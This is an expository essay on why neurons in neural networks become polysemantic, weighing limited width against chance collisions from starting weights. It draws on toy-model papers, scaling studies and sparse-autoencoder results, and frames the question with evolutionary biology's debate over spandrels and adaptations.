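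The baseline network gave each of 50 features its own neuron and ignored the other 50. When an ignored feature is present, it is positive half the time, with a mean square of 1/3. The average squared error is therefore 1/6 for an ignored feature and 1/12, or about 0.083, over all 100 features. The trained network had a lower error and its neurons were polysemantic, so it appeared to be computing in superposition.

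Braun and colleagues built the network to test a method for splitting a network's weights into components. They suspected that its solution depended on sparsity less than computation in superposition should. They could not settle whether the network was computing in superposition, so they used a separate term, "compressed computation".

Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to a detail of the architecture. A fixed random matrix E first turned the 100 features into a vector with 1,000 dimensions, and its transpose turned the result back into 100 outputs. Random directions in 1,000 dimensions are only nearly perpendicular, with dot products of around 0.03. The residual connection therefore delivered EᵀEx instead of x, and the neurons had to make up the difference. Their real target was

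ReLU(x) + Mx, with M = I − EᵀE,

where I is the identity matrix. Each output thus also depended slightly on the other 99 features.

Bhagat and colleagues then trained a plain network on this target and varied M. With M = 0, the network no longer beat the baseline on sparse inputs. With random numbers in M, the advantage returned. It grew as the standard deviation of those numbers rose to about 0.03, then shrank.

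To test whether the mixing had merely helped training find a shared solution that would work without it, they took a network trained with mixing and continued training it on the clean target. Its loss went straight back to the baseline. Shi and colleagues note that these are single runs without error bars, and Bhagat and colleagues could not fully explain the trained network. Weights that they built by hand from M beat the baseline but not the trained network. The experiments still make it very unlikely that the advantage came from computing 100 ReLUs with 50 neurons.

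They found a second way to beat the baseline. When features were common, with p above about 0.2, the networks used one neuron for each of half the features and gave the others a roughly constant output close to their average. This lowers the loss without computing any additional ReLUs.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, looked for a version of the task that does produce shared computation. (Stefan Heimersheim is an author of all three papers.) They removed the residual connection, so the target was exactly ReLU(x), and set p to 0.02. The network computed ReLU for only 50 features when they trained it on squared error, but for all 100, about equally well, when they trained it on the fourth power of the error. Every exponent they tried above 2, from 2.5 to 8, had the same effect. The shared network's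 fourth-power loss was about 28 times lower than the baseline's, and about 26 times lower than that of a baseline with a constant output for the ignored features.

In the shared network, each feature strongly activates a set of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belongs to the sets of 10 to 12 features. Fifty neurons can form about 2.1 million different sets of five, so 100 features can easily have sets that overlap little. To check that these sets identify the features, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim took the activations that one feature produced and placed them on another feature's neurons. The second feature's output was the strongest for every pair they tested.

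Which features share a neuron makes surprisingly little difference to the loss. When all the weights were described with only three numbers, the loss was 1.13 times that of the trained network if the learned sets of features were kept, and 1.12 times if they were replaced with artificial sets adjusted to reduce overlaps. In this network, the loss explains why features share neurons, but it hardly explains why a particular neuron serves one group of features and not another.

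### Why the loss decides whether sharing pays

A short calculation shows why training on squared error did so little to encourage sharing. When one feature is present at strength 1, the output is a weighted sum of 50 fixed vectors, one for each neuron, so all possible outputs lie in a single space of at most 50 dimensions. The 100 correct outputs are perpendicular vectors of length 1. Their squared distances from any 50-dimensional space through the origin add up to exactly 50, so the total error cannot be lower than that. The baseline already reaches this total, with an error of 0 for half the features and 1 for the rest, so sharing can at best match it as long as features appear one at a time.

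Mixing changes this limit because the correct outputs are no longer perpendicular, and they are larger along some directions than others. The network can use its 50 dimensions for the directions where the outputs are largest and get below a total of 50. This fits Bhagat and colleagues' finding that the neurons mostly read from and wrote to the 50 or so directions that M strengthens.

A fourth-power loss favours many small errors over a few large ones. An error of 1 on one output has about the same sum of squares as errors of 0.32 on ten outputs, but the fourth powers add up to 1 for the single error and about 0.1 for the ten. Sharing neurons produces many small errors, so this loss favours sharing.

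We can estimate how much squared error the shared network accepts in return. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found that it returns about 81% of the correct value when a single positive feature is present. Let A be the matrix whose columns are the network's outputs for the 100 features, each alone at strength 1. Its diagonal entries add up to 81, and its rank is at most 50, so its squared entries must add up to at least 81²/50 ≈ 131. The total squared error is then at least

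100 − 2 × 81 + 131 = 69,

compared with 50 for the baseline. Most of this error consists of small false outputs for absent features. On single positive features, the shared network is thus at least 38% worse than the baseline by squared error, although it is far better by the fourth power.

The readout also matters. The absolute-value network and the earlier storage model share neurons between features when trained with ordinary squared error, probably because both end in a ReLU. The ReLU removes negative interference, so the outputs can span more dimensions than the layer has neurons. The compressed-computation networks have a linear readout, which can't remove this interference or add dimensions.

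Having more functions to compute than neurons is therefore not enough to make sharing worthwhile, even when the features are sparse. A language model's training loss measures only errors in the final prediction, so for a layer inside the model, the later layers determine whether one large error raises the loss more than many small ones. Unless we know which raises the loss more, we can't tell whether such a layer is closer to the network that shared its neurons or to the one that ignored half its features.

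## Telling the causes apart in trained networks

Without a complete list of a trained network's features, we usually can't calculate how much the network gains when features share neurons. But the two main explanations make different predictions about how many neurons respond to several features, which features share a neuron, and how the loss changes when we separate those features.

### What each cause predicts

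If features share neurons only because there are too few neurons, sharing should nearly disappear once the layer has a neuron for each feature. Chance collisions decline much more slowly, as n²/4m for n features and m neurons. A layer of ReLU neurons could have far fewer collisions than this formula gives, but if pairs form at random, their number should still halve each time m doubles.

This test works only if n stays the same as m grows. Language has many rare features, and a wider model probably learns more of them. If n doubles whenever m doubles, then n²/4m doubles too, and chance collisions affect the same fraction of neurons at every width. The ratio of features to neurons also stays the same, so a layer with too few neurons is just as short of space. Both theories then predict a constant fraction of shared neurons, so comparing a small model with a large one can't tell them apart.

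If features share neurons by chance, two networks with different random starting weights should almost never have the same pairs sharing a neuron. With n features and m neurons, a given pair shares a neuron with probability 1/(2m) in one network and 1/(4m²) in both. There are about n²/2 pairs, so we expect about n²/(8m²) to repeat. For 10,000 features and 10,000 neurons, the expected number is 0.125 pairs, even though each network has about 2,500 shared neurons. The theory that features share neurons because width is limited doesn't predict the amount of agreement as precisely. In the toy networks described earlier, separate runs agreed closely only when the features were strongly correlated. Agreement well above the chance level is therefore evidence against random collisions, but a lack of agreement is consistent with both theories.

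If neurons respond to several features because the network has limited width, rare and unimportant features should share neurons, while common and important ones should have their own. If the cause is random starting weights, common features should share neurons about as often as rare ones, because those weights don't depend on how common a feature is. Checking whether the features that share a neuron occur together is less useful, because under either explanation they should seldom do so.

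The most direct test is to separate two features that share a neuron and measure the loss. If the layer has unused neurons, one feature can move to one of them without raising the loss. In a crowded layer, it has to disappear or overlap with another feature, so the loss rises. Adding a neuron for the feature should lower the loss in a crowded layer and make little difference in one with unused neurons.

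The theories also differ on timing. If chance puts two features on the same neuron, the starting weights already show which features will share one, and the overlap becomes clearer as each feature's other weights shrink. If the cause is a lack of room, sharing should increase as the network learns more features, and the data should predict the pairs better than the starting weights do. Finding shared neurons early in training is weak evidence by itself, since longer training can remove the sharing.

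| Measurement | Too few neurons | Chance collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Number of shared neurons as m grows and n stays fixed | Nearly zero once m reaches n | About n²/4m |
| Same pairs from different starting weights | Depends on how strongly the features are correlated | Almost never |
| Which features share | Mostly rare or unimportant ones | Common and rare ones alike |
| How often the two occur together | Seldom | Seldom, because training separates many of the others |
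| Loss after moving one feature to an existing neuron | Rises | Stays the same or falls slightly |
| Loss after adding a neuron for it | Falls | Hardly changes |
| When the sharing appears | As the network runs out of room | At the start, in pairs that the starting weights predict |
| Neurons used by each feature | Often several, with different partners on each | One, by the end of training |

Some polysemantic neurons, such as the broad ones that Jermyn and colleagues found, fit neither column. Any count should therefore separate neurons that respond to two or three unrelated features from those that respond to hundreds.

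### Evidence from wider networks

In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) compared the losses of language models of different widths with two predictions from a toy model. The toy model is a variant of Elhage and colleagues' model in which some features are much more common than others.

If the network stores only the m most common features, its loss comes from the ones it drops. Suppose the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to 1/i^α, with α above 1. The total frequency of the dropped features, and therefore the loss, is then proportional to 1/m^(α−1). If the network instead stores all the features along overlapping directions, its loss comes from interference. The squared dot product of two such directions in m dimensions averages about 1/m, so the loss falls as 1/m for a wide range of α.

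These predictions differ greatly for language, where the frequencies of tokens (words and pieces of words) follow a power law with α close to 1. If models dropped the rare tokens, the exponent α − 1 would be close to zero, and widening the model would hardly reduce the loss. Liu and colleagues fitted the losses of OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The part of the loss that depends on width m fell as 1/m^(0.91 ± 0.04). Doubling the width therefore removes about 47% of this part, compared with 50% for an exponent of exactly 1. Published results for the Chinchilla models, another family of language models, imply a similar exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06.

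The fit is good evidence against the idea that these models store only the most common tokens, but it is much weaker evidence about neurons. Liu and colleagues treated each token as a feature and examined only the language-model head, the final matrix that turns the residual stream into a score for every token. Vocabularies have tens of thousands of tokens and the residual stream has at most a few thousand dimensions, so the rows of this matrix have to overlap. The coordinates of the residual stream also aren't strictly neurons.

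Liu and colleagues also found that the squared overlaps between the rows fall roughly as 1/m, as they would for random directions. For 50,000 directions of length 1 in 1,000 dimensions, the lowest possible average squared overlap is 0.00098, and random directions average 0.00100. This measurement therefore can't show whether training arranged the directions to reduce interference.

The exponent has other possible explanations. Larger models are usually deeper as well as wider, and some theories that don't involve overlapping features also predict a loss proportional to 1/m. In one, many parts of a network perform the same task with independent errors, and averaging over more parts reduces the total error. Liu and colleagues did not settle why language models store tokens in this way. They suggested that the training loss may contribute, since it can be lower when even an unimportant token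 has a direction that overlaps negatively with the others.

In an older study, *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee and colleagues removed a neuron that responds to French text from models of different sizes. According to Shi and colleagues, this raised the loss by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters but by only 0.2% in one with 6.9 billion. The comparison measures how much each model depends on one neuron, which doesn't tell us how many features that neuron responds to. If wider models gave each feature its own neuron, we might expect removing the French neuron to still raise the loss substantially, but a larger model may have several neurons for French, so that removing one does little harm.

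The same study found more telling evidence in early layers, where single neurons responded to a compound word and also to unrelated sequences of words. The sum of three neurons' activations separated one compound almost perfectly from the other combinations of tokens. Winner-take-all competition would have left that compound on a single neuron, so the pattern better fits a layer with more features than neurons, though Gurnee and colleagues did not show that this was the case. Shi and colleagues add that the compound might be a combination of finer features.

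Models of different sizes differ in many ways. Kong and colleagues avoided part of this problem by splitting neurons while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed. Accuracy improved more when the network had fewer neurons to begin with, and the gains generally grew with the number of four-input combinations it had to detect. With eight neurons, the gains levelled off at about 16 combinations. Adding neurons also improved image classifiers trained on FashionMNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

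Even random splits help, because they reduce interference between combinations. Two combinations of four inputs each can interfere on a neuron only if it receives all eight inputs. If we divide each such neuron's inputs at random between two new neurons, each new neuron has a 1/2⁸ chance of receiving all eight. There are twice as many neurons, so the expected number of cases of interference falls by a factor of 2⁷, or 128. But random splits can also separate the four inputs of a single combination. With eight original neurons, more than a third of the combinations would have no new neuron that receives all four of their inputs, which may be why random splits gave only part of the gain.

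These results match the prediction that adding neurons lowers the loss in a crowded layer. They are less useful for judging whether a language model's layers are crowded, because Kong and colleagues deliberately started with few neurons and left transformers for later work. Splitting a neuron also adds a ReLU and changes the connections, so reduced interference may not explain all of the gain in the image classifiers.

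Some trained networks may have enough room for their features. Shi and colleagues report that Yıldırım (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on one layer of a time-series forecasting transformer and found that large parts of the dictionary stayed inactive. Making the dictionary wider changed forecasting performance by only 0.214% on average. Yıldırım concluded that this model does not need superposition to forecast well. The result covers one layer and depends on the autoencoder having found the right features. But if neurons in such a layer turned out to be polysemantic, a lack of room would be a less likely explanation.

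Mixture-of-experts models, which run only some of their neurons on each input, offer another test. A neuron that stays off requires no computation, so these models can dedicate more neurons to rare features. Elhage and colleagues therefore predicted that these models would have less superposition. Shi and colleagues found no direct test of this prediction.

### Overlaps that recur in different models

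If starting weights alone determined which features overlap, the overlaps in two independently trained language models would match only by chance. Gong, Lai and colleagues (2025) looked for matching overlaps in Pythia-70M and GPT-2 Small in *Signal in the Noise*. They used sparse autoencoders with 32,768 learned directions, or latents, at each location in the two models. Another language model wrote a short description of each latent.

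Gong and colleagues searched for pairs of latents that had unrelated descriptions but directions with a cosine above 0.4, and that had a counterpart pair with similar descriptions in the other model. They found 459,229, including one that pairs locations with data types in programming languages. A cosine of 0.4 is large, since two random directions in a space with 768 dimensions, the width of GPT-2 Small's residual stream, typically have a cosine of about 0.04.

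They then tested whether these overlaps carry over to larger models. They took snippets of text that strongly activate one latent of a pair, placed them before a prompt, and checked whether words related to the other latent moved into the model's 30 most likely next tokens. With Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, location words did so in 28.2% of cases, compared with 24.5% for random snippets. For science words, the figures were 48.2% and 42.2%. But for number words in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, snippets from low-overlap pairs worked slightly better than snippets from high-overlap pairs. The transfer was unclear for several other types of word.

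Gong and colleagues argue that these results challenge theories that treat polysemanticity as an accident of training. The results do count against pure chance as an explanation of which features overlap, because independent starting weights can't make two models overlap the same features. They are weaker evidence against the collision theory of individual neurons, because the study compared the directions of latents. Two directions can overlap strongly by sharing small contributions from many neurons, so a model could have both recurring overlaps between directions and random collisions on its neurons.

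The number of recurring pairs is also hard to interpret without knowing how many would recur by chance. A dictionary of 32,768 latents contains about 537 million pairs, and several latents may have nearly the same description, so some pairs in one model will resemble a pair in the other by chance. An inaccurate description can also make two related latents look unrelated.

The statistics of language could produce recurring overlaps whether or not width is limited. The toy networks described earlier place "December" near "Christmas" because the words appear together. To look for similar hidden relationships, Gong and colleagues asked two language models to judge the recurring pairs. At least one judge found a plausible connection in 27.7% of them. In a separate test on 3,800 pairs, a judge compared each pair with another whose descriptions were equally similar but whose directions overlapped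 much less. It chose the strongly overlapping pair as more related 64.3% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Some of the apparently unrelated pairs therefore probably share a real connection. For example, Gong and colleagues suggest that texts about Beethoven's deafness may explain a pair that links him with frustration or suffering.

There is less evidence about when sharing appears. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics*, studied how fast a small network learns 1,024 features of different frequencies. The network learned common features first when it had a dimension for every feature, but learned common and rare features in parallel when it had fewer dimensions. In the second case, its loss fell roughly in inverse proportion to time during the middle of training. The feature directions in that case were random and fixed, so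 the features overlapped from the first step. The experiment therefore shows how overlap can affect learning, but it can't show when training produces overlap.

### Errors in counting polysemantic neurons

Testing how the number of shared neurons changes with width requires counting them accurately. A neuron that responds to "bank" in sentences about money and in sentences about rivers may only be detecting the word, which is a single feature, even though the unrelated meanings make the neuron look polysemantic.

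Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, measured how much of the overlap in neural activations comes from shared word forms. They used 407 nouns and verbs with at least two distinct meanings, and compared pairs of sentences in a two-by-two design:

| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Same word | "bank" as a lender in both sentences | "bank" as a lender, "bank" as a riverside |
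| Different word | two synonyms | two unrelated words |

The study measured the cosine similarity of MLP neuron activations for two kinds of pairs: the same word used with different meanings, and synonyms. In all nine models tested, from 110 million to 70 billion parameters, activations were more similar for the same word with different meanings than for synonyms. In the largest, LLaMA-2-70B, the average similarities were 0.117 and 0.076, respectively.

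They summarized the difference as

R = (same word only − same meaning only) / (both the same − both different).

If word form adds an amount a to the similarity and meaning adds b, then R = (a − b)/(a + b), and word form's share of the combined effect is (1 + R)/2. In GPT-2, R falls from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last, so word form's share falls from 87% to about 65%. In LLaMA-2-70B, R averages 0.45, which gives a share of a little over 70%. These shares assume that the two effects are additive. Ait Hou and Hwa found a deviation from additivity of less than 0.04 in every model, but in LLaMA-2-70B the most and least similar conditions differ by only about 0.09, so the share for that model is rough.

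Some of this overlap is expected because both occurrences of "bank" enter the model as the same embedding vector. R is already 0.71 in GPT-2's embeddings, barely below its value in the first layer. The neurons' response to the word form may therefore come largely from the input.

The effect on the count of polysemantic neurons is much smaller than these percentages suggest. For neurons that a standard score flags as polysemantic, about 57% of the pairs of activating inputs with ambiguous words shared a word form, but this figure describes pairs of inputs, not neurons. When Ait Hou and Hwa corrected the score, they reclassified 6.5% of the flagged neurons in layer 6 of GPT-2 and 10.4% on average over all layers. They consider this a lower bound because the correction covers only the 50 strongest detectors of each word.

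Word form could still distort comparisons between models and layers. In the first layer, R is 0.74 for GPT-2 and 0.91 for Pythia-12B, and it falls considerably in later layers of both. Differences in the number of flagged neurons may therefore partly reflect how strongly each layer responds to word form.

A more basic problem is that people can find patterns in almost any set of examples. In an experiment by Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021), cited by Shi and colleagues, observers looked at the inputs that most strongly activated neurons and random directions. They could confidently describe patterns for 82% of the random directions and 80% of the neurons. A clear pattern in a neuron's strongest examples is therefore weak evidence that the neuron represents that pattern, and two patterns are weak evidence that it represents two features. The patterns also varied between collections of texts,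 so combining examples from several collections could make a neuron look more polysemantic.

This result mainly shows that a count needs a control, such as the same procedure applied to random directions. It does not show that random directions are as meaningful as neurons. Olah and colleagues found that random directions in an image network looked meaningful less often than neurons did, and we would expect little difference between the two in a layer without a privileged basis.

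In *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, Gupta and Kumar (2025) tried to build controls into their measure of polysemanticity. For each channel in two stages of the image classifier ResNet-50, they took the 50 image patches that activated it most and sorted them into clusters. They scored how well the clusters were separated, how closely they matched image classes, and whether each one matched a distinct phrase. They then compared each score with a randomized baseline and multiplied the results. Channels in the later stage had higher scores. Inserting a patch that matched one of a channel's clusters into an image raised the channel's activation more than inserting a random patch did.

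One of Gupta and Kumar's three controls is flawed. To get a baseline for how well the clusters separate, they rotated all the patch vectors together, but a rotation leaves every distance between the vectors unchanged, so the rotated patches form equally clear clusters. For the second score they shuffled the class labels, which is a valid control.

Methods based on the strongest activations can also undercount polysemantic neurons, as they would in the absolute-value networks of Elhage and colleagues. We don't know whether these errors roughly cancel out or whether they change with width.

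### How to measure each cause's share

In a review of the field's open questions, Shi and colleagues judged that what causes superposition is only partly understood. The two causes operate in different settings, but nobody has measured how much each contributes in a trained network.

Shi and colleagues propose measuring a layer's packing degree, which is the number of features from a fixed list that a given type of decoder can read from the layer, divided by the layer's number of dimensions. A value above 1 would show that the layer stores more features than it has dimensions, but no one has reported this number for a trained network. Such a value also wouldn't establish why a particular neuron responds to several unrelated features, since a layer could store extra features and still have some neurons where features overlap by chance.

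To measure the causes separately, researchers would need a network whose features they know. A synthetic task with 1,000 generated features would be a safer start than a board game. Models trained on board games are promising because the rules define many properties of a position, but these models may also learn properties that nobody listed. Researchers could train networks with 500, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 neurons in one layer and keep everything else the same. They would repeat each size with several sets of starting weights and train until the number of neurons responding to several features stopped changing.

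Researchers could count the neurons shared between features by switching each feature on and off while holding the others fixed, and recording which neurons change more than they do when the feature labels are shuffled. Suppose they found 300 shared neurons at width 2,000, 60 at 4,000 and 30 at 8,000. The last two counts are inversely proportional to width, as expected from chance collisions, and extending that pattern to width 2,000 gives 120. Chance collisions would then explain about 40% of the shared neurons at that width, and the other 180 would come from something that extra width removes.

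Researchers could then test individual pairs of features by moving one of the pair to an unused neuron, or to a newly added one if none is unused, and continuing training briefly. The control would be a copy of the network with the same number of neurons and the same extra training, but with the pair left together. If the loss falls only when the layer gains a neuron, the layer was crowded. If moving the feature to an existing unused neuron leaves the loss unchanged, the pair did not need to share.

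A third test would repeat the training with the same data in the same order, changing only the starting weights of the neuron that the two features ended up sharing. If the features now share a different neuron, something other than the original neuron's starting weights brings them together. If they no longer share one, those starting weights may be responsible for the original overlap, but any small change can alter the course of training. Researchers would therefore also need runs that change only an unrelated neuron's starting weights, to see how often the features separate anyway.

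The width test and the starting-weight test could point to different causes for the same neuron. In a crowded layer, lack of room may explain why features share neurons at all, while the starting weights determine which two end up together. The experiment should therefore report both the fraction of shared neurons that disappears when the layer has enough room and the fraction of feature pairs that changes when only the starting weights change.

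## What it means to call shared neurons an adaptation or a byproduct

Suppose a layer represents cats and cars on one neuron, and the loss rises when we separate them. This shows that the sharing is useful now, but not why it arose. Training may have put the two features together because that lowered the loss. Or they may have started together by chance, and later layers came to rely on the arrangement. Evolutionary biologists have long argued about whether what a trait does now explains why it exists.

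### Current use and origin

The central dome of St Mark's in Venice rests on rounded arches, with four tapering triangular spaces, called spandrels, between them. A dome on rounded arches always leaves such spaces, as Gould and Lewontin (1979) point out in *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*. The artists used these existing spaces for mosaics, each showing an evangelist with a man below pouring water from a pitcher. The mosaics fit so well that the spaces might seem to have been made for them.

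Gould and Lewontin wrote that biologists too often split an organism into traits, proposed a use for each one, and proposed another use if the first failed. In one of their examples, a biologist named Barash placed a stuffed male near the nests of two pairs of mountain bluebirds, once before the females laid eggs and twice afterwards. The returning males became less aggressive each time, towards both the stuffed bird and their mates. Barash explained that males have less reason to fear a rival once the eggs are there. But the males may have learned to recognize the stuffed bird. Barash could have checked by showing it to a male for the first time after the eggs were laid.

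Gould and Lewontin listed several other reasons why a trait might exist. A gene variant can spread through a population by chance, even if it brings no advantage. A trait can also be a side effect of selection for something else. And populations can reach equally good solutions by different routes. On windy coasts, the West Indian land snail *Cerion* almost always has a white, thick, squat shell. The shell can become white in at least two ways, thick in two and squat in three, and all 12 combinations occur in the Bahamas. Selection explains why the shell is white, thick and squat, but probably not why two islands have different combinations.

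In *The exaptive excellence of spandrels as a term and prototype*, Gould (1997) defined spandrels as "necessary byproducts of another decision in design". Such byproducts can still be useful. The unfused seams in young mammals' skulls help them through the birth canal. Darwin noted that young birds and reptiles, which hatch from eggs, have these seams too, so the seams probably did not arise to help with birth. In *Exaptation*, Gould and Vrba (1982) used the term "exaptations" for traits like this, which are useful now but which selection did not build for their present role.

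Biologists still disagree about the merits of the 1979 critique, as *The Elephant and the Spandrel* notes. The critique's most practical lesson is to compare an adaptive explanation with a specific alternative. *Splendor and misery of adaptation* (2016) argues for starting from the neutral hypothesis that chance alone produced the trait. For shared neurons, the collision count n²/4m can serve as this neutral starting point.

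### Explaining a network through its training

Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models develop during training, made a similar criticism of interpretability research in *Interpretability Creationism* (2023). Researchers usually examine only the finished network and explain its structures by what they seem to be good for. But a structure may be a side effect of training. It may also be vestigial, like the human tailbone, if the network relied on it early on and later replaced it. Saphra proposed running the same analysis on several checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved during training. The finished network is enough to support some claims, such as that a neuron responds to cats.

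In *The Parable of the Prinia's Egg*, Saphra describes a case where the training history changed the conclusion. BERT, a language model that fills in missing words, has components called attention heads, some of which link grammatically related words, such as a verb and its subject. Removing these heads damages the model more than removing others, which suggests they matter. Yet across 25 independently trained models, how strongly the heads linked such words did not correlate significantly with either loss or grammatical ability.

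Checkpoints from training showed that the pattern appeared abruptly after about 20,000 steps, as the loss fell steeply, and that grammatical ability jumped soon afterwards. Grammatical ability stayed poor when Saphra and colleagues suppressed the pattern throughout training, and the jump came earlier when they encouraged it. This is good evidence that the pattern helps the model learn grammar, although encouraging it did not improve the model's performance in the long run.

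Some neurons in image classifiers respond strongly to only one class, such as cats. In Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025), Saphra points out that classifiers perform better if researchers prevent such neurons from developing during training. The presence of these neurons therefore doesn't show that the classifier needs them. We shouldn't treat monosemantic neurons as the natural outcome and look for a cause only when neurons are polysemantic.

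In *Evolution as Explanation*, Kim (2022) criticizes neuroscience on similar grounds. Neuroscientists often explain a neural code by showing that it is efficient and crediting natural selection. If the code looks inefficient, they can suggest that it serves some other goal, such as robustness, so the explanation can never be proven wrong. Kim wants them to consider random genetic drift as well.

The effect of drift depends on the selective advantage s and the effective population size Nₑ, which is usually smaller than the number of breeding animals. If mutations in both directions are equally common, a population is e^(2Nₑs) times as likely to end up with the better of two gene variants as with the worse one. With s = 0.00001, this factor is only 1.2 when Nₑ = 10,000, but about 485 million when Nₑ = 1,000,000.

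Kim adds that drift can change more at the lower levels of an organism, as long as the levels above still work. A small group of neurons in the lobster produces a rhythm that moves food through its gut. Researchers simulated more than 20 million versions of this circuit with different biophysical settings. About 20% produced a similar rhythm, so the settings can drift while selection maintains the rhythm.

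Trained networks also have this freedom. The task loss depends only on the output, so hidden neurons can differ without changing the loss if later layers compensate. Jermyn and colleagues, for example, trained networks that reached equal loss with different neurons. A network has no population size, but a small difference in loss can still have little effect, such as when two features rarely appear together.

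### What counts as an adaptation in a trained network

A trait of a trained network is an adaptation if it exists because it lowered the loss during training. The loss here means everything training minimizes, including any penalties on weights or activations.

An adaptation does not have to be optimal. *Adaptationism and Trait Individuation* (DiFrisco and Ramsey, 2023) cites an earlier analysis that separates the claim that selection was an important cause of a biological trait from the stronger claim that selection fully explains the trait and the trait is locally optimal. Similarly, a toy network whose feature directions form a pentagon may have reached that shape by lowering its loss, even if a different polygon would lower it further.

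A shared neuron can be used by the network without being an adaptation. If two features land on the same neuron by chance and later layers learn to read them, removing the neuron will raise the loss, even though the features did not come to share it because sharing lowered the loss. An adaptation may also no longer do anything, if it lowered the loss only early in training.

Researchers may be able to read information from a structure that the network itself does not use. *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience* (2023) compares such structures to heart sounds. The "lub-dub" has an intricate structure and predicts the heart's activity well, so someone could wrongly conclude that it helps the heart work.

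Saying that sharing lowered the loss also requires a comparison. DiFrisco and Ramsey discuss a proposal by the biologists Reeve and Sherman that a trait counts as an adaptation only relative to a stated set of alternatives. In the toy example with one dimension and two sparse features, sharing gave a lower loss than dropping a feature. Giving each feature its own dimension would have reduced the loss to zero, but there was no second dimension. In a wider layer, each feature could have its own dimension, so sharing would need another explanation.

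### Classifying the cases

Neither Saphra nor the biologists classify polysemantic neurons this way, so the table is an interpretation based on their definitions, not an established result.

| Trait | Why it is there | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Packed directions in a layer with too few dimensions | Storing more features lowered the loss | Adaptation |
| A neuron's mixed response to packed directions | There are more features than neurons | Spandrel |
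| A neuron's mixed response to rotated directions | The directions don't line up with the neuron axes | Spandrel, in a looser sense |
| Two particular features on one neuron despite spare neurons | Both started out strongest on that neuron | Chance |
| A neuron that responds to x + y in a network that multiplies x and y | The sum helps compute the product | Adaptation |

Packing feature directions together is the clearest example of an adaptation because we can calculate how much the loss would rise if the network dropped the extra features. Training also arranges the directions in ways that limit interference.

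The feature directions determine how the neurons respond. If there are more features than neurons, some neurons must respond to several features, however the directions are rotated. Without this packing, mixed responses are not strictly inevitable, because some rotation would give every feature its own neuron. But a random rotation almost never lines up exactly with the neuron axes, and if the axes don't affect the loss, training doesn't push the directions into line with them.

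A chance collision combines adaptation with coincidence. In the model of Lecomte and colleagues, concentrating the dog feature on one neuron is an adaptation because it lowers the penalty, and the same is true of the airplane feature. It is a coincidence that both features end up on the same neuron. Since features with opposite signs don't interfere in this model, the sharing doesn't reinforce itself.

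This resembles genetic drift, the random spread of a gene variant, except that drift adds new randomness in every generation, while all the randomness in this model is in the starting weights. A closer comparison is a new population founded by a few immigrants, which Gould and Lewontin describe as a very strong form of random sampling. The founders' genes happen to differ from those of the population they left, and their descendants inherit the difference.

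Many crowded layers probably combine adaptation and chance, as the snails do. In the network that Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim trained on fourth-power loss, for example, sharing neurons is the adaptation, while the particular grouping of features seems to be one of many that work about equally well.

### How the choice of trait changes the answer

These classifications depend on what we count as a trait. DiFrisco and Ramsey use the human chin as an example. Its shape has probably undergone some sexual selection, which would make the shape an adaptation by some definitions. The protruding bone may still be a byproduct of changes elsewhere in the skull and jaw.

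Packed directions raise the same difficulty. Storing extra features lowers the loss, but the interference from their overlap raises it. A layer that stores more features than it has dimensions can't avoid overlap, so we could call the overlap a spandrel. The adaptation would then be the larger number of features and the spacing that keeps interference low.

Olson (2019) points out in *Spandrels and trait delimitation* that adaptation by natural selection requires variation, so calling a trait an adaptation could be a serious error if the trait cannot vary. When 100 features all affect a layer of 50 neurons, at least one neuron must be mixed, meaning that it responds to several features. But training can vary which neurons are mixed and how many features each one responds to. When the hidden neurons have a ReLU, as in some of Elhage and colleagues' networks, the neuron axes affect the loss,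 so the way features are distributed over neurons can be an adaptation. Calling a mixed response a spandrel, or byproduct, is therefore safest in layers without a privileged basis, where the neuron axes have no such effect.

The answer for chance collisions also changes if we ask about the whole layer. With 256 features and 1,024 neurons, a given pair has a 1 in 2,048 chance of sharing a neuron, so a different random seed would almost certainly have put dogs and airplanes on separate neurons. But we expect about 16 shared neurons in each network. If collisions are roughly independent, the probability of having none is e⁻¹⁶, or about one in nine million. Some sharing is therefore a predictable byproduct of random starting weights and the penalty, even though which features share a neuron is an accident.

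We should therefore be wary of claims like "most polysemantic neurons are adaptations". DiFrisco and Ramsey argue that we can't test whether most traits are adaptations unless we can count traits without already assuming the answer. If we counted only the properties of a network that lower its loss, all of them would be adaptations by definition. Questions about a specific trait, such as why one neuron responds to both cats and cars, don't have this problem.

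### One network is not a population

Natural selection changes a population because individuals with some traits leave more offspring than others, whereas gradient descent adjusts the weights of a single network without any reproduction or death. Saphra says the two are not literally the same process.

The word "adaptation" can still apply despite this difference. Gould and Lewontin describe sponges and corals that are well suited to the currents around them largely because the currents shape them as they grow. Genetically identical parts of a colony can take different forms in different places. Gould and Lewontin call this adaptation without selection. Training a single network is closer to this than to Darwinian evolution.

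Actual selection occurs when researchers train many networks and keep the best one, as Elhage and colleagues did when they chose from 1,000 runs at each setting. If lucky starting weights lead to useful sharing, choosing the network with the lowest loss makes that sharing more likely to appear in the published result. The choice among runs then helps explain why the sharing is there, even if luck produced it.

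Claims about why a neuron is shared are much easier to test than most claims about the origin of a biological trait. Biologists usually have to reconstruct an organism's history from incomplete evidence, whereas researchers training a network can save every checkpoint, compute the slope of the loss at any step, and repeat the training with one change.

### Accidents that become useful

A collision that begins by chance can become useful later. If noise enters the hidden layer, a neuron that represents dogs and airplanes with opposite signs can produce less error than separate neurons, as the earlier calculation showed. In Gould and Vrba's terms, the sharing would be an exaptation if it benefited the network only after chance had put the features together. If the noise was there from the start and helped cause the sharing, the sharing would be at least partly an adaptation.

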